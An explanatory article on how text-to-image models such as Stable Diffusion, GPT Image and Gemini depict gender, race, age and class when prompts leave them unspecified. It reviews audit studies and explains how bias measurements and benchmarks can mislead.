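# Demographic bias and stereotyping in text-to-image models, and what commercial release would require

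## What is a text-to-image model, and what counts as demographic bias?

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning model that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E made the technique widely known in January 2021. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in 2022, and chatbots such as ChatGPT now commonly generate images too. Many generated images show people, and many prompts include little or no detail about who those people should be. Demographic bias is a systematic pattern in how a model depicts people when the prompt doesn't specify who they are, or in how it portrays a group named in the prompt. It covers which genders, skin tones and ages appear, and the roles, clothes and surroundings that go with them.

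### From a prompt to a picture

When someone types "a photo of a doctor" into a commercial chatbot, the image model may never receive those exact words. When OpenAI connected DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the image model and could refuse to write one, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (OpenAI's published account of the model, its tests and its safeguards). The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can also reason about a basic prompt and search the web before making the picture, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that product. The expanded request might be "a doctor in a white coat in a bright hospital corridor" or "a South Asian woman doctor in her forties". In the second case, the language model has chosen the doctor's demographics before the image model starts.

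Next, a text encoder turns the words into numbers that can guide image generation. Many systems use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list built around common words in English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

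CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each converts its input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a shared space. Each round of training used 32,768 images and their captions. To teach the networks to match them, training moved each image's point towards the point of its own caption and away from the points of all the other captions. CLIP therefore learned the word "doctor" from the pictures that web pages tended to pair with it, rather than from a definition. The word ends up close to white coats and stethoscopes, and to whatever sort of person those pictures usually showed.

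For this reason, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) call the encoder the first entry point for bias in their survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. If the encoder places "doctor" nearer to "man" than to "woman", the encoded prompt leans towards a man before it reaches the generator. Some systems add an encoder trained only on text, which can also bring in associations from written language. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, combines two CLIP-type encoders with T5, a text-only language model, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*.

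The generator has usually been a diffusion model. To train one, developers take captioned images and add random noise, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to make the image unrecognisable. The network sees the noisy image and the caption and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats, typically for somewhere between 25 and 1,000 steps. The encoder's numbers influence the prediction at every step, steering the image towards what the prompt describes. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation needed by running these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network then expands into pixels. Stable Diffusion grew out of that work. Such models also have a setting called guidance,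 which makes images fit the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied.

The system generates a picture of a doctor from a learned probability distribution over images rather than looking up a stored photograph. Given the words in the prompt, some pictures are likely and others are rare, and the random noise at the start determines which one comes out.

Models built into a chatbot often generate images in another way. A chatbot writes by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it, and the same method can produce pictures if they are expressed as tokens. The first DALL·E worked this way. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and trained a network on 250 million image-caption pairs from the internet to predict each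 caption and image as one sequence. OpenAI used diffusion for later versions of DALL·E, then returned to tokens in March 2025 with the image generator in GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this generator as autoregressive, which means that each new piece depends on the pieces before it.

A token-based model generates the doctor token by token, and each token narrows what can plausibly follow. Once the model has generated the tokens for a beard, the rest of the face will most likely be a man's. The conversation can also affect the image. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presents the use of chat context and uploaded images as an advantage. It is one, but it also means that the same five words may produce a different doctor in a new chat than at the end of a long one.

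Many recent systems mix the two methods. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes purely token-based models from two kinds of hybrid. In the first kind, which includes BAGEL, a single network handles both text and images but produces the images by diffusion. In the second, which includes Qwen-Image, a model that understands text and images processes the prompt and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion model. *Argus-Unified* (2026) adds designs that use diffusion for text as well. GPT-4o may also be a hybrid, since a sample picture in OpenAI's announcement shows a whiteboard on which tokens pass through a diffusion stage to become pixels, but this is weak evidence of how the product works. The choice of design matters less for demographic bias than what the designs share, which is that they all learn from images and text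 and return one draw from a learned distribution.

The finished image of the doctor is usually checked before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026. OpenAI runs policy checks on the request before generation, and a safety model then inspects the finished image and blocks it if it violates policy, for instance on sexual content or violence. These layers make it harder to locate a bias, because a test of the public product measures the combined effect of the rewriting, the encoder, the generator and the filters. Researchers can measure the encoder and generator alone by downloading an open model and running it without those additions.

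### What the prompt leaves open

A sentence can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, age or skin tone, but a photograph of a face cannot leave these out. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, trace much of the problem to this difference. The prompt "a boss addressing workers" is grammatical without stating anyone's gender, but a picture needs that and other missing details. They expected a model to fill these in using correlations in its training data. Prompts also leave out details unrelated to a person's appearance. For "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", what counts as breakfast or a pet depends on where the woman lives.

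Hutchinson and colleagues considered two ways to handle details that a prompt leaves unspecified. A system could keep the picture as vague as the text by showing a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. That may work for a diagram, but few people who ask for a photo of a doctor want the doctor's face hidden. A system could also return a set of images that covers the range of interpretations, so that a request for "a boss" shows many different people. The researchers thought this was more practical, but conceded that it leaves open how to measure diversity and which possibilities to include.

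A prompt that leaves such attributes open is underspecified, and a single image made from one is very little evidence about the model. A model that drew men and women equally often would still produce a male doctor half the time, but it would produce twenty men in a row only about once in a million attempts. Researchers therefore submit the same prompt many times and count who appears. OpenAI used 20 samples per prompt in its 2025 tests. The counts estimate the distribution the model has learned, which a user who generates one image cannot see. They always measure perceived gender or perceived race, because a generated face has no person behind it whose identity could be checked.

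### Kinds of bias

A model's demographic default is the kind of person it usually depicts for an underspecified prompt. If nearly every image it generates for "a photo of a doctor" shows a light-skinned man of about fifty, that is its default for that prompt. The same model may have a different default for "a photo of a nurse".

Representation skew is the difference between groups' shares of the generated images and their shares in a stated reference distribution, so its size depends on the reference. If 80 of 100 generated doctors look male, men are overrepresented by 30 percentage points compared with equal shares and by 20 points compared with a country where 60% of doctors are men. Compared with a country where 80% are men, there is no skew. Smith and colleagues find that both equal shares and real-world statistics are used as targets. They use "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness"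 for the standard used to judge it, a distinction that much of the literature blurs.

Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the training data, or than another named baseline. If women appeared in 30 of every 100 training images with "engineer" in the caption but in only 10 of every 100 generated images of engineers, the model would have amplified the skew. If the figure were 30 in both, the model would have copied the skew. Smith and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any shift away from the proportions in the training data, but that would include a model that drew a higher proportion of women than its data contained. A model that reproduces its training data faithfully can still amplify skew relative to the workforce, if photographs on the web were already more skewed than the profession.

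A model stereotypes when it links a group to roles, traits, clothes or settings that the prompt did not ask for. Counting how often each group appears will not detect this, because a model could draw women as half of all doctors but place every one of them at a child's bedside while the men operate. Stereotyping also persists when the user names the group. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people in the Global South probed image generators for failures, includes the example of the Bunt community of Karnataka, India, depicted in unexpected "tribal clothing". Participants from Karnataka and Punjab also reported scenes of child labour that the prompt did not call for.

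Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define stereotyping more exactly. Their definition was written for text but suits pictures fairly well. It says that stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the characteristic they share as a mark of belonging to the group. A generator that put every East Asian student in front of a board full of equations would be stereotyping, even if the picture were flattering. A related failure occurs when the model contradicts an explicit prompt. Smith and colleagues cite prompts such as "boy feeding woman", which can produce a picture of a woman feeding a boy.

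Two other problems are often called bias but need separate treatment, because their causes and remedies differ. The first is unequal image quality. A model may draw some groups less competently than others, as in a case that Smith and colleagues cite of white torsos with Black limbs. They suspect the compression step in particular, because it may discard details that were rare in training, such as specific skin tones or facial structures. A model could include every group in the right proportion and still draw some of them badly.

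Bias can also come from uneven filtering, in which a safety filter blocks requests or images involving certain groups more often than others. In one case from the same survey, a user asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and was told the request might not follow the content policy. The generator may have been able to draw the person. An audit that counts only finished images would miss the refusal, and retraining the generator would not fix it.

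### Portrayal and allocation

Research on fairness in AI distinguishes representational harm, which comes from how a system portrays a group or leaves it out, from allocative harm, which comes from how jobs, loans and other goods are distributed. For a long time, researchers focused mostly on allocative harm. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) attributes this focus to the systems then in use, which screened job applicants or estimated whether borrowers would default, and to the fact that shares of a good are easier to quantify than portrayals. An image generator produces depictions and doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan, so the harm it can do directly is representational.

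One system can cause both representational and allocative harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of software that disproportionately misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers. The representational harm is that it reinforces an idea of who does technical work. If a university uses the software in recruitment, it also causes allocative harm by keeping qualified women out of the pool. Unequal image quality does not fit neatly into either category. Shelby and colleagues, whose scheme *Back to the Communities* (2025) applies to image generators, call it a quality-of-service harm because the product works worse for some users, who may have to do extra work to get a usable result.

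Representational harm can take several forms. Engelmann and Susser describe work that looks for it in patterns across hundreds of images, such as doctors usually appearing as men, even though no single picture of a male doctor is objectionable. Other work looks for individual images that demean people, where one instance is enough to count as harm. A group can also be absent, or appear only in the dress and symbols of a dominant culture, which researchers call erasure. Repeatedly sampling "a photo of a doctor" is a good way to find aggregate patterns but may entirely miss demeaning images and erasure.

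People also disagree about when the harm occurs, though the vocabulary partly hides this. Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does from its effect in the world, and count the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy as an effect that occurs as soon as the system produces the output. On that view, an audit of images can provide much of the evidence of harm. A reader who thinks a picture does harm only when it changes what someone believes or does will also want studies of the people who look at the images. Establishing allocative harm from an image generator requires that further evidence on either view, because nobody loses a job or a loan until someone acts on the images or on a belief they helped to form.

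## Whom do image generators depict when the prompt does not say?

Researchers began testing this soon after Stable Diffusion's public release in 2022. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had the model generate 100 images for each prompt, which began "a photo of the face of" and ended with a trait or an occupation. "An attractive person" produced faces with blue eyes, pale skin or long straight hair. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, though none of the four prompts mentioned race.

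For ten occupations, the team compared the images with US labour statistics for 2021. About 99% of the generated software developers counted as white, against 56% of real ones. Every generated flight attendant counted as female, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs. Some results reversed the pattern in the statistics. A larger share of US cooks than of US chefs is white, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the images matched the prestige of each job more closely than its actual workforce. The team sorted the faces with CLIP, which Stable Diffusion also uses to guide image generation, so the percentages partly reflect how the model's own encoder groups people.

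*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) covered 146 professions and three systems. The researchers ran a captioning model over the images and counted how often it wrote "woman" or "man". Women made up 38% of the gendered captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2, while US labour statistics put women at 47% of these professions. To study ethnicity without labelling faces directly, they generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into 24 visual clusters, and checked which clusters the profession images resembled. They reported that DALL·E 2 was again the least diverse, followed by Stable Diffusion 2 and then 1.4.

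That ranking is a little surprising, because Bianchi and colleagues had seen a range of skin tones and genders in DALL·E's pictures of occupations, which they credited to OpenAI's safeguards. But they looked at the first page of results, while Luccioni and colleagues counted across 146 professions. OpenAI may also have changed the product between the two tests.

### "A person" and "someone"

Occupations carry their own associations, so a test of a model's most basic default must use prompts that don't name one. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, February 2026) tested two commercial models this way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times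 on each model, producing 3,200 images.

An automatic classifier labelled 96.4% of the faces white. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 faces Black or Asian, and it labelled 38 of GPT's faces Black and 6 Asian. The faces were young, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. Gemini produced 93.7% women, while GPT produced 70.6% men, though GPT's figure depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

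| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT almost never drew women when prompted with "a human being", but drew a clear female majority for "someone", so an audit that used only one of these prompts would have reached a conclusion that depended on the wording. Balestri suggests that "someone" is associated with women inside the model, but he could not inspect the model to check. He also used both models through their developer APIs, so the same prompts may produce a different mix in the ChatGPT or Gemini app.

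Skin tone varied more than the racial labels suggest. The Fitzpatrick scale runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. About nine in ten of GPT's faces were type I or II, and none were type V or VI. For "a person", more than half of Gemini's faces were type III. Makeup may explain some of the difference between the models. Both often drew women with blush and warm contouring, which darken the measured colour, and nearly all of Gemini's people were women.

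### Occupations across four generations of one model

Gupta and Brown (September 2026) examined whether the problem fades as models improve in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five phrasings of each prompt and 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. In their US labour figures, women's share averages about half across the 20 occupations when each counts equally, so an equal gender split and workforce statistics give almost the same overall benchmark.

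Men appeared in 76.4% of the images, and in 57.6% of those for the ten historically female occupations. Women are 82% of US social workers but only 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. They are 48% of US scientists but between 1% and 18% of those that the four models generated, depending on the model.

Gupta and Brown found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more women than earlier versions did, mostly in historically female jobs. The overall share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In historically female jobs, it fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In historically male jobs, it stayed at roughly 95%, and the share of pilots drawn as men rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in earlier versions. On average, occupations were 28.9 percentage points from an even split in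 the oldest model and 29.1 in the newest.

Results also became more sensitive to phrasing. Across five phrasings of the same occupation prompt, the share of men had a typical standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which produced about 70% men for five occupations, compared with 84% from the Stable Diffusion models. The test used only 20 images per occupation, so it is at most weak evidence of a difference.

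### Why "male bias" is too simple

The prevalence of men in web images does not fully explain Balestri's results. He cites earlier research in which image searches for "person" returned mostly men, so two models that merely copied the web should both lean male. Google's model instead produced women 94% of the time. He suspects that Google overcorrected while OpenAI stayed closer to its raw data, but he had no access to either company's training process. A different choice of training photographs, such as one with more advertising portraits, could produce the same pattern.

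The split extends beyond two products. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, first released in February 2026, Wei, Gulati and colleagues asked eight openly available models, four Western and four Chinese, for 1,000 portraits each of "a person". Four models produced mostly men, two produced mostly women and two were close to even. The two most extreme models, Proteus (97% men) and SANA (95% women), are both Western.

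The gender of the people depicted depends as much on the job in the prompt as on the model. For *T2IBias* (November 2025), Sufian, Distante and colleagues had nine people label 5,000 images of ten professions from five open models. Every model depicted nurses and caregivers as female in practically every image. Chief executives were all male in the images from Kandinsky 3.0 and Qwen-Image, and 97% male in those from FLUX.1-dev. An overall count can miss this kind of segregation. For example, *BAFIS* (June 2026), an audit of occupation prompts in English and German, reports an equal gender distribution for DALL·E 3, which would be possible even if all the nurses were women and all the engineers men.

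A male skew is well documented for prestigious and technical occupations, but it doesn't hold for image generators in general. Adding women to every generic prompt would move GPT Image 1.5 closer to balance and Gemini further from it. Balestri's pooled figure of 61.5% women describes neither model.

Audits of the same model can also produce conflicting results. *BiasIG* (April 2026), a comparison of eight open models, places SDXL among the newer models that depict men and women in fairly balanced numbers but have poor racial diversity. Gupta and Brown found SDXL the most male-skewed of the four models they tested. The two teams used different prompts and scores, which may be enough to explain the difference.

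### Race and age

Racial defaults are more consistent than gender defaults. BAFIS found mostly white faces with both English and German prompts. Gupta and Brown found that 59% of the workers in their generated images looked white, with the share rising from 57% in the oldest model to 62% in the newest.

Choosing a reference distribution is harder here, because a mix of people that is disproportionately white by world standards might match a particular town. Mucher, Pham and colleagues addressed this in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (November 2026), using a technique from US antidiscrimination law. They wrote prompts that gave a place, an occupation or a surname for which racial statistics are published, then compared the images with those statistics. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large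 Turbo or FLUX Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied.

Wei and colleagues compared the faces generated by eight models with both world and regional populations. Three of the models produced more than 80% white faces, though the team estimates that white people make up roughly 11% of the world's population. Western models came closer to matching the populations of the United States and Europe, but most of the Chinese models produced too few Asian faces to match China's. Prompting in Chinese didn't fix this, and it increased the share of white faces for three of the four models. In one of them, Kolors, the share of women also fell from 46% with the English prompt to 0.3% with a gender-neutral Chinese one.

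Hunyuan-DiT, another Chinese model, was the exception, with about 90% Asian faces. Sufian and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen-Image, where East Asian people appeared in 95% to 99% of the images for every profession except politician, for which 98% showed white people. But when Wei and colleagues used Qwen-Image with an add-on for facial detail and prompted it for "a person", 20% of the faces were Black. A model's default in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another.

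Wei and colleagues conclude that Western and Chinese models share much the same biases. The regional averages did differ far less than individual models within each region. But averages of four very different models tend to resemble one another, so this comparison exaggerates the similarity. The evidence for a shared bias toward young faces is stronger. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces, and older adults were underrepresented relative to every reference population.

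Some groups' underrepresentation is visible only when several attributes are counted together. If youth, sex and race were independent, world population figures would imply that 5.3% of faces would be young Black women. The models averaged 1.3%, and four of them produced none, in most cases because they hardly depicted Black people. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, Black people made up 13.9% of faces and women 17.2%, which together with its share of young people implies about 2.3% young Black women. The actual figure was 0.6%, a shortfall that separate counts of gender and race would not reveal.

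### The newest commercial models

Evidence on the latest products is thinner, and most of it consists of stereotype scores rather than counts of who is depicted. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026) used 1,831 neutral prompts and had a vision-language model rate how stereotyped each image was, from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest average of the four models at 3.49, followed by Qwen-Image at 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 at 3.16. GPT Image 2 also matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, against 78% for Stable Diffusion 3, so better prompt-following evidently does little to reduce stereotyping in details the prompt leaves out.

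Nano Banana 2's lower score is an average over only the images it returned. The model returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly prompts about race, religion and professions. If those prompts were the ones most likely to produce stereotypes, the score understates the model's tendency to stereotype.

*EmergencyBias* (August 2026) compared seven models on emergency scenes with no demographic details in the prompt. A higher score means more skew in gender, age and skin tone. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, sold as Nano Banana 2, had the lowest overall score at 17.6. GPT Image 1.5 scored 24.6, while FLUX.1-dev and a recent version of Qwen-Image both scored about 37. The skews were larger in emergencies than in ordinary scenes, especially for gender. These results and those from IMPLICIT-Bench give some reason to think that Nano Banana 2 is less skewed than its rivals, but they do not show that it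 is balanced. Neither benchmark includes ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Nano Banana 2.1.

### Emotion and income

A prompt word unrelated to demographics can still change who appears. After the neutral portraits, Wei and colleagues asked their eight models for a happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful or disgusted person, again 1,000 times each, bringing the total to 56,000 faces. "Angry" raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8% and halved the share aged 20 to 39. "Disgusted" raised the share of white faces from 49% to 81% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26% to 2%. "Happy" changed the demographic mix least.

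These shifts only partly match human stereotypes. People tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women, yet all four negative emotions produced more men in the generated images. Sad and fearful faces were each about 73% male, compared with 58% for the neutral prompt. The team also reports that an automatic rating system judged many more of the disgusted faces unattractive, 46% against 3.4%. A grimace might lower anyone's rating, so the demographic counts are the stronger evidence.

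Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested three commercial generators in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, presented at a student workshop of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics in March 2026. They requested ID-style portraits for 210 occupations and described each person as coming from either a "high" or a "low" income family. Only that word changed between paired prompts, so the choice of occupations cannot explain the difference between the high- and low-income portraits.

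Darker skin was uncommon overall but appeared far more often when the prompt mentioned a low income. In the high-income portraits, 96% of faces fell in the lighter half of the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, compared with 69% in the low-income portraits. For OpenAI's GPT-5 Image mini, the share dropped from 98% to 60%, and the average face was 1.6 steps darker in the low-income portraits. The average darkened by 1.5 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.8 for xAI's Grok 2 Image. When the researchers added instructions for a neutral expression, a plain background and no makeup, the gap narrowed slightly in all three models, but by too little to rule out chance. Another AI model graded the skin tones, which is a weakness, though a grader that rated every face too light or too dark would not create a gap between the two sets.

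### Objects made "for" someone

Stereotypes can also appear in pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (August 2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues generated 2,700 images of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears with GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and SDXL. For each object, one prompt named only the object and eight others added an intended user, as in "car for women". They generated 20 images per prompt with each model.

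Someone who asks for a cup for elderly people may well want a different cup, so a change of design is not a fault in itself. The uniformity stands out more. In 193 cases, all 20 images shared the same value for some feature. Every car that Imagen generated for women was red, and every car for men was charcoal grey. Every cup that GPT Image-1 generated for elderly people was a sippy cup. GPT Image-1 also put Chinese characters and national flags on laptop screens for Asian users, and the words "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people.

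Choi and colleagues also argue that image generators default to a middle-aged, white customer when the prompt doesn't specify one, because naming those groups changed the objects least. The case for age is reasonable. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average change was 0.24 for middle-aged people and 0.33 for elderly people. The case for race is weak, since the figures for white, Asian and Black people were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28. SDXL's objects changed least, but some of its apparent fairness is probably a failure to follow the prompt, since 12% of its images broke instructions, for example by including people when the prompt asked for none.

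### When the prompt names a group

A prompt that names a person's nationality still leaves the clothes, house and street unspecified. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for images of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and Iraqi's cars were in bad condition. Images of "an Ethiopian man" often showed someone who looked malnourished, and images of "an Iraqi man" could include scenes of war.

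Users could not reliably correct this by asking for the opposite. "An African man and his mansion" still produced a simple or broken-down house, although a Google image search for the same words could find a real mansion. Adding "wealthy" put the man in a suit but left the house as it was. "A white poor person" mostly produced darker-skinned faces, some with blue eyes. Given "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL·E drew the visibly disabled woman listening to somebody else. When the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it drew the woman leading the meeting.

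Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023, as Balestri recounts, that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. They also found that its images sexualised women from outside the West and made them look alike.

Most of these examples come from 2022 and 2023, and Bianchi and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate the problem rather than to estimate how often such images occur. Newer models probably make fewer outright errors. BiasIG found that they did better when the prompt specified people's attributes, but in scenes with several people the remaining mistakes still tended to follow stereotypes. Participants in Going PLACES reported unexpected tribal clothing and child labour from India, which shows that stereotyped settings had not disappeared by 2026.

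Researchers can now test the effect of nationality terms on a larger scale. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, an October 2026 audit of 27 systems including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, combined 14 national or ethnic terms with two sexes and eight occupations. A design like this can separate the effect of "Nigerian" from that of "nurse", which a handful of pictures cannot do.

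Researchers have done much less to quantify depictions of disability, caste and aid-campaign imagery than depictions of gender and race. Much of what they know about depictions of disability comes from asking people. Smith and colleagues describe interviews and focus groups in which participants recognised stereotypes of disability, class and culture in generated images and called them disparaging. Such studies can show that people recognise a stereotype and object to it, but not how often a particular model produces it.

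## How is bias measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

An audit of an image generator estimates how often the model depicts each kind of person for a given prompt. Researchers choose the prompts, generate many images from each, label the people in them, compute a score from the labels, compare it with a reference distribution, and report the score's uncertainty. The choices made at each step can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between models.

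### From prompts to a score

Researchers need prompts that produce images whose subjects they can count. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) prompted six open models with "a surgeon" and often got a group of people. "A portrait of a surgeon" reliably produced one person, and an added phrase about realistic photography kept out cartoon-like pictures. They still had to replace 68 of their 15,000 images, mostly because these showed a man and a woman together or nobody at all. These prompts make counting easier, but plain portraits leave out the settings and activities in which many stereotypes appear.

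Suppose a model produces 100 images for "a photo of a scientist" and the labellers see a woman in 20 of them. The reference distribution is 48% women, the US workforce figure that Gupta and Brown use. In the formulas below, p is a group's share of the images, q is its share in the reference distribution, k is the number of groups, and Σ means the sum over all groups.

| Measure | Formula | Scientist example |
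|---|---|---|
| Gap from the reference | p − q | 20 − 48 = −28 points |
| Normalised entropy | −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ k | 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Σ p log₂ (p ÷ q) | 0.24 bits |
| Share of heterogeneous outputs | prompts whose images show more than one group ÷ all prompts | 1 of 1 |

The gap is the easiest to interpret, but it covers one group at a time. Entropy covers any number of groups but ignores the reference and the direction of the skew, so 80 women and 20 men would also score 0.72. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the whole mix with the reference. It is 0 when the two match and has no fixed upper limit, so a value such as 0.24 is hard to interpret on its own.

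The share of heterogeneous outputs is the crudest of the four measures. A set with one woman and 99 men counts as heterogeneous, just as an even split does. The result also depends on how many images the researchers generate. If a model generated women 5% of the time, about 64% of sets of 20 images would count as heterogeneous, compared with more than 99% of sets of 100.

The usual 95% interval for a share p, measured from n images, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Here the share is 20% and the interval is about 12% to 28%. Since 48% lies far outside this range, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The formula is unreliable when the measured share is near 0% or 100%. If none of the 100 images showed a woman, the interval would have zero width, although a model that drew women 3% of the time would produce such a set about one time in twenty. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval,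 avoid this problem.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for how well the reference figure fits the prompt. The fit can be poor, as it is for "scientist". The 48% reference figure combines physicists, of whom about 20% are women, with biologists at about 50% and psychologists at about 75%. The gap is zero if physicists are the right comparison and 55 points if psychologists are.

Audits also commonly measure the distance from a target without saying how large a gap is acceptable, according to Smith and colleagues. One exception they describe used a band of 5% on either side of US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell inside it. Testing against a band that narrow requires large samples. With 100 images of an evenly split occupation, a model that matched the workforce exactly would still land outside the band about 27% of the time.

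### Pooled and composite scores

If one prompt produces only men and another only women, pooling equal numbers of their images gives a normalised entropy of 1, the best possible score, even though each prompt on its own scores 0, the worst.

Vandewiele and colleagues generated 500 images of surgeons and 500 of nurses with each of six models. Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 2.1 and HiDream-I1-dev drew every surgeon as a man and every nurse as a woman. An auditor who pooled the two jobs would report perfect gender balance for all three models. Averaging the gaps of +50 and −50 would also hide the bias, because they cancel out. The auditor has to score each prompt separately, average the absolute gaps, and report the spread as well as the average.

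Composite scores create further problems. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) averages three numbers: the difference between the shares of women and men, one minus the normalised entropy, and the proportion of stereotyped terms among selected words in the image captions. A score of 0 is meant to indicate fairness and 1 maximum bias. The best score for any model and prompt was 0.06, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 received for "a doctor performing surgery in a hospital".

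Surgical masks and gowns explain much of that result. They hid the doctor's gender in 42% of the images. Another 24% showed men and 34% showed women, so the true share of men could be from 24% to 66%. The benchmark's published figures suggest that "unknown" counted as a third gender, in which case the masked doctors made the output look more diverse. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that the masks artificially lowered the score, but they still recommend prompts with protective clothing as a way to reduce bias. That recommendation is hard to accept, because a mask hides the doctor's gender without changing whom the model tends to depict.

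The benchmark's "bias amplification" score can't show whether a model exaggerates the bias in its training data, because the formula doesn't use that data. The score adds up each group's distance from an equal share. Jaiswal and colleagues treat any total above 1.0 as evidence of amplification, but a model that copied its training data exactly could also score above 1.0.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a woman in all 15 of its images of doctors, which gave it a composite score of 1.00. Its reported amplification was 0.00, but the benchmark's own formula gives at least 1.0 when every image shows one gender. The sample is also very small. A model that drew women 82% of the time would draw women in all 15 images about one time in twenty.

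### A reference distribution for race

In their proxy audit, Mucher and colleagues use US census data on the occupation, place or surname in each prompt as the reference. They chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. US courts and agencies accept such variables as indirect evidence of discrimination, for example when a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

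They compared each set of images with the census using total variation distance, ½ Σ |p − q|, which is the share of images that would have to show a different group for the two distributions to match. It runs from 0 to 1 and would be 0.28 in the scientist example. Because of chance, even a model that matched the census exactly would score roughly 0.06 with 100 images and a racial mix like that of the United States.

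The average distance was 0.310 for FLUX Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Although the first two scores are nearly equal, Imagen underrepresented Black people more than the other models did, and never reached the census figure for any prompt where that figure was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census partly because it generated many Asian people, including for "a CEO" and "an actor". Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 in all three models.

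Mucher and colleagues picked the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group is most strongly represented, so many of the prompts involve an unusual racial mix. This makes it easier to detect a model that ignores context, but these averages do not describe ordinary use, and a different selection would have produced different ones.

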